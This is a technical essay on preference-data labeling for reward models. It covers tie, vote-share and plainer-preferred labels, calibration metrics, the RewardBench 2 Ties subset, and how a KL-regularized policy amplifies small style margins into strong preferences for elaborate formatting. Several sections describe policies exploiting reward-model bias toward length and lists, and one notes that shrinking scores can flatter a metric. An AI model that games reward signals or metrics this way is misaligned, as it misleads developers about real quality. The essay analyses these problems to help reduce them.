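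The test set should contain equal numbers of pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter, and people should carefully judge the content of the responses. Each treatment also needs several training runs. In the CROME experiments, when a reward model that scores each response separately was trained on the original data, its safety accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across three runs, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

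The computing cost would be modest, at about $14,400. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that one RRM training run costs about $300, and five treatments at three pool sizes, plus a baseline, would take 48 runs with three repeats each. Collecting the human votes would add to the cost, but the votes would also show whether a tie is an accurate label for the pairs in the pool.

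## What the label does to calibration and to the trained policy

Dividing every score by ten wouldn't change a reward model's ranking accuracy, but the model would then predict nearly even odds for most pairs, and a policy trained on the smaller scores would change much less. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure the size of the margin between two scores, which affects both the predicted probabilities and the policy.

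### Three meanings of calibration

In the standard sense, calibration compares a reward model's probabilities with how often people choose each response.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' miscalibration rate measures how often a model's preference differs from the human majority's, regardless of the probability the model assigns. A model that gave the majority's choice a 99% chance in every pair would have a miscalibration rate of zero, even if a third of the readers had chosen the other response each time.

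Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use "calibration" to mean removing a bias from the scores of a trained reward model. They assume that each score is the sum of the response's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus from the average score of responses of similar length and subtract it. This needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average, although the worst-affected model lost about a point. The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length on average, so if longer answers really are better, it subtracts points that reflect real quality.

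This kind of correction can make a model less calibrated in the standard sense. In the toy model, elaborate responses score 0.85 points more than plain ones. Subtracting that difference makes all scores equal, so the model gives elaborate responses a 50% chance of winning, although they won 70% of the time.

The standard sense of calibration is the useful one for choosing a label, because every label on a style-only pair implies a probability that people will choose each response.

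### When 65% of readers prefer the formatted version

Suppose 65 of 100 readers choose the formatted version of an answer over a plain version with the same content. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces this share when the formatted version leads by

log(65/35) ≈ 0.62

A reward model trained only on such pairs would learn a different lead from each label. With a tie label, the lead is zero and the model predicts that 50% of readers will choose the formatted version, which is 15 points too low. With a plainer-preferred label, the lead becomes negative and keeps falling; at −0.62, the model predicts 35%. With a soft target equal to the vote share, the lead settles at 0.62.

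In practice the developer mixes these pairs with ordinary comparisons. The toy model starts with 100 comparisons, of which elaborate answers won 70. The table shows what happens when the developer adds 100 style-only pairs on which 65% of readers prefer the elaborate version. The last two columns give the error in the predicted share, in percentage points.

| Label on the added pairs | Style weight | Predicted share choosing elaborate | Error, style-only pairs | Error, ordinary pairs |
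|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs added | 0.85 | 70% | 5 | 0 |
| Vote share | 0.73 | 67.5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced tie | 0.41 | 60% | 5 | 10 |
| Plainer-preferred, capped at zero | 0 | 50% | 15 | 20 |
| Plainer-preferred | −0.62 | 35% | 30 | 35 |

With 100 ties, the model is no worse calibrated on style-only pairs than without them, because the ordinary comparisons pull the prediction above 65% and the ties pull it below. With 1,000 ties, it predicts 52%, which is 13 points too low. Tie labels therefore harm calibration more when they succeed in moving the prediction close to 50%.

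### Vote shares as a fourth option

A developer who wants calibrated probabilities can ask people to vote on the style-only pairs and use the share who chose the plainer response as a soft target. This requires no special code, because entering each vote as a separate strict preference gives the same loss on average.

A vote for "no difference" counts as half a vote for each side, as in Liu and colleagues' analysis, where people who see a tie pick at random. If 50% of readers pick the formatted version, 20% pick the plain one and 30% see no difference, the formatted version's share is again 65%.

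The developer should use individual votes, because majority verdicts exaggerate the preference. If each reader independently has a 65% chance of choosing the formatted version, a majority of three chooses it 72% of the time, and training on those verdicts would produce a reward margin of 0.94 instead of 0.62. Three votes are also too few to set a separate target for each pair. A unanimous result gives a target of 0 or 1, which no finite reward margin matches. It is safer to pool the votes for each style and type of prompt and give every pair in the group the same target.

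A vote-share target still corrects part of the bias, because better content can't explain votes between responses that differ only in style. In the example, these votes move the style weight from 0.85 toward 0.62, which reflects only readers' preference for the formatting itself.

A reward model trained on vote shares still gives a bonus for lists, and the policy can earn it by adding them. Vote shares suit a developer who wants the reward model to predict people's choices, but not one who wants style to have no effect on reward. Collecting votes also costs more than labeling the pairs as ties.

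A vote share also doesn't measure how much each reader cares. Suppose 65 readers gain one unit of satisfaction from a list and the other 35 lose three units. The list wins the vote, yet average satisfaction falls by 0.4 units. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that Bradley–Terry training on readers with different hidden preferences amounts to a Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives rather than by their average benefit to readers. It also cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used dataset from Anthropic. The paper's own reward model produces a range of possible scores for each response, and the range splits into more clusters as annotators disagree more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly assigns a probability to each of several ratings.

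Such a model can represent both readers who love lists and readers who hate them. Training the policy still requires one number per response, so the developer has to decide how to combine the scores. An average gives all readers equal weight, while a cautious estimate near the bottom of the range penalises styles that some readers strongly dislike.

### Why counting winners gives no credit for indifference

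Bharadwaj and colleagues' two metrics, skew and miscalibration, use only the sign of each margin. In the toy model, adding 1,000 ties cuts the elaborate response's lead from 0.85 to 0.07, but skew stays at 100% because the elaborate response still leads in every pair. Adding 41 pairs labeled in favor of the plainer response instead makes the lead slightly negative, and skew drops to 0%. Skew therefore makes the ties look useless and the one-sided labels look like a complete fix, although the two models score responses almost identically.

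A model that gives both versions exactly the same score does worse still on these metrics. The formula counts equal scores as not favouring the exaggerated version, so the model has a skew of 0%, as if it always preferred the base version. Its miscalibration equals the share of pairs in which people preferred the exaggerated version, which is about 90% for lists and 21% for jargon. If tiny random differences broke the ties, miscalibration would be about 50% on both. None of these figures shows that the model is indifferent to style.

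The measure of human preference has the same gap. Judges could answer "Tie", but the written formula records only whether the majority favoured the exaggerated version, so a majority for "Tie" counts as not favouring it. The published percentages suggest that the researchers left out undecided pairs instead (for jargon, 20.9% is 19 of 91). Either way, a reward model gets no credit for scoring two responses equally when people see no difference.

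Two other measurements do detect indifference: the typical size of the margin on held-out style-only pairs, and the ordinary loss on individual human votes. In the 65% example, this loss averages 0.65 at the calibrated lead of 0.62, 0.69 at equal scores and 0.83 at a lead of −0.62. The loss is therefore only slightly higher for a neutral model than for a calibrated one, but much higher for a model that confidently prefers the less popular version.

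### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, includes 102 prompts that test whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score "red" clearly above a wrong answer but give "red" and "green" similar scores.

The score for this subset, called Ties, combines two tests. The first requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. The second requires the margin between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant doesn't change the result, because it scales the margin and the gap equally. It does change the average margin on style-only pairs, so a developer can make that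 average look better by shrinking every score.

Two open 70-billion-parameter reward models scored near the top of those tested in 2025. One, trained by Malik and colleagues, scored 88.3%, and the other, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 86.2%. Malik and colleagues also trained smaller models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, separately and together. The table gives the Ties score of the best model for each combination.

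| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

With the same combined data, scores range from 60.6 to 87.6 depending on the starting model, so labels are evidently not the only factor in whether a reward model treats equal answers equally. With only 102 prompts, differences of a few points may be noise.

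Some later work doesn't use this score. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the subset because it doesn't fit the study's evaluation, leaving 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. *VERA* (2026) keeps the subset but has judges select an answer, and warns that its results aren't comparable with the published scores, which use margins. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a collection of benchmark results covering 188 models, lists RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

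The Ties prompts also compare answers that differ in content, such as "red" and "green", so a model could score these equally and still add a point for every bulleted list. RM-Bench has the data for a closer test. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the benchmark as presenting each right and each wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Its accuracy scores compare right answers with wrong ones, but the same data would also show how much a reward model adds for Markdown when the answer is otherwise the same. Dividing that amount by the average margin between right and wrong answers in the same style would make the measure independent of the scale of the scores. The short versions are less suitable because shortening a detailed answer usually removes some content.

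### Can ties also shrink margins that reflect content?

In the linear theory of Moya and colleagues, ties weaken only the style weights, because content is equal within each pair. A neural network may not separate style from content. For example, one internal feature might respond to both bullet points and thoroughness, since they often occur together.

Take the extreme case, in which the score depends on one such feature, with weight v, and bullets raise the feature as much as real thoroughness does. In 100 comparisons between answers in the same style, the more thorough answer wins 75 times. The fitted weight is log(75/25), or 1.10. Adding 100 ties between plain and bulleted versions changes it to

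v = log[(75 + 50) / (25 + 50)] ≈ 0.51

The more thorough answer's predicted chance of winning has fallen from 75% to 62.5%. Ranking accuracy is still 75%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the change. Multiplying all the scores by 2.15 would restore the 75% prediction, but it would also restore the full bonus for bullets. If the model had separate features for bullets and thoroughness, the ties would reduce only the bullet bonus.

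Real networks probably fall somewhere between these cases, but there are few direct measurements. In the translation experiments with tie-aware losses, the models kept sizeable margins on clear pairs, which suggests that they could still separate good translations from bad ones. However, those experiments are only loosely related to style-only pairs.

The RM-Bench results of Wang, Donoway and Murfet give a second indirect check. Their method adds no ties, but weights each ordinary comparison by how it affects accuracy on different parts of the benchmark, then retrains the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style favoured the wrong answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style favoured the right one. Where both answers had the same style, it fell only from 70.6% to 69.1%. A more detailed version of the method raised same-style accuracy by 0.6 points, but the gain where style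 favoured the wrong answer was smaller, at 10.2 points. Reliance on style can therefore fall substantially with little loss of accuracy on content, although accuracy doesn't measure whether the margins shrank.

A developer can check this by measuring the average margin, before and after adding ties, on held-out ordinary pairs whose responses have the same style. If that margin falls by as much as the style margin, the ties have only rescaled the scores.

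### How a small lead becomes a large change of style

During reinforcement learning, developers usually keep the policy close to a reference model, the language model they started from. They maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

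At the optimum, moving probability from one response to another can't raise the total. This requires r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] to be the same for every response y, where r is the score, π is the policy's probability and π₀ is the reference model's. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula in full, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it back to statistical physics and control theory. For the two responses in a style-only pair, it implies

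π(elaborate)/π(plain) = π₀(elaborate)/π₀(plain) × exp(lead/β)

where the lead is the elaborate response's score minus the plain one's. If the scores are equal, the ratio doesn't change. With a lead of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the ratio grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A reference model that wrote each version equally often would become a policy that writes the elaborate version 99.3% of the time. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main training runs. At that setting, the same lead would multiply the ratio by about 22,000.

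The next table applies the formula to the toy model. The reference model writes the elaborate version 20% of the time, and the last two columns show how often the optimal policy does.

| Style-only pairs added | Style weight | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 58% | 99.9% |
| 100 with vote-share targets (65%) | 0.73 | 52% | 99.7% |
| 100 balanced ties | 0.41 | 36% | 94% |
| 1,000 balanced ties | 0.07 | 22% | 34% |
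| 40 plainer-preferred | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 plainer-preferred | −0.62 | 7% | 0.05% |

Using 100 ties to halve the style weight barely helps at β = 0.1, because the ratio depends on the lead divided by β. To keep the ratio from more than doubling, the lead must stay below β log 2, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. Even with 1,000 ties, the lead is slightly above this limit.

Good calibration doesn't prevent the problem either. If 65% of readers prefer the elaborate version and the reference model writes both equally often, a policy trained on a calibrated reward model writes the elaborate version 65% of the time only when β = 1. At β = 0.1, odds of 65 to 35 become 488 to 1. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a finding that people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. At β = 0.1, a reward model that reproduced those shares and attributed the whole preference to length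 would multiply the ratio of long to short responses by between 11 and 205.

Style shifts easily because the reference model already writes in both styles. Moving from 20% elaborate to 100% adds at most log 5, or 1.6, to the KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.16 points at β = 0.1. The style weight of 0.85 is several times larger. By contrast, always giving an excellent answer that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts incurs a penalty of 0.92 points. A policy can therefore earn the style reward long before it finds much better content.

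These figures are for the optimum, and training usually stops earlier. They also hold only if the scores keep their original scale. But the direction of the change doesn't depend on reaching the optimum.

Choosing the best of several samples involves no β. If a developer draws 16 answers with the same content from a model that writes 20% of them elaborately, at least one will be elaborate 97% of the time, and any positive lead for the elaborate style is enough to select it. If the answers also differ in content, a small lead matters only when their content scores are close.

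Experiments on trained policies give some support for removing score advantages that come from style. Huang and colleagues used their length-corrected scores to choose winners among a model's own responses, then trained the model on those choices. In all four combinations of language model and reward model, the trained model had a higher length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, but that adjustment itself discounts long answers.

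Average benchmark scores are a poor way to detect a change in style. Malik and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models that scored between 49.8% and 68.7% on RewardBench 2, and the policies' average scores on a set of downstream tasks all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The developer also needs to measure the length and formatting of the policy's answers.

### Equal scores preserve the reference model's habits

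If two versions have equal scores, the optimal policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference model does. This is useful when the reference model formats answers well, such as by using tables for comparisons and prose for simple questions. It is a drawback when the reference model puts bullets in 80% of its answers, because a neutral reward model leaves that share at 80%. To lower it, the developer would have to retrain the reference model on plainer examples or reward the plainer style.

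A small reward difference is enough to move the policy from 80% elaborate answers to 20%. The ratio of elaborate to plain answers must fall from 4 to ¼, a factor of 16. At β = 0.1, this requires the plainer response to lead by 0.1 × log 16, or about 0.28. A soft target of 0.57 for the plainer response would produce this lead if nothing else in the data affected style. In the toy model with 100 plainer-preferred pairs, the plainer response leads by 0.62, which would reduce the elaborate share to under 1%.

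The overall share of a style can also change without any reward for style. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones are elaborate, so 40% are elaborate overall. A reward for correctness alone would move the policy toward 60%, because the policy would write more correct answers, and those are more often elaborate. An increase in a style during training therefore doesn't prove that the reward model favours it. The margins on held-out style-only pairs can show whether it does.

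Equal scores also preserve the balance of styles only if the KL penalty is strong enough. Without the penalty, a policy that always uses one of two equally rewarded styles gets the same average reward as a policy that uses both. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy toward a few outcomes, and that the penalty only opposes this push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related failure in which training tends to concentrate on ever fewer valid outputs when β is small and the policy can't represent the exact optimum. A weak penalty may therefore produce a policy that writes nearly every answer in one style, even though the reward model scores both styles the same.
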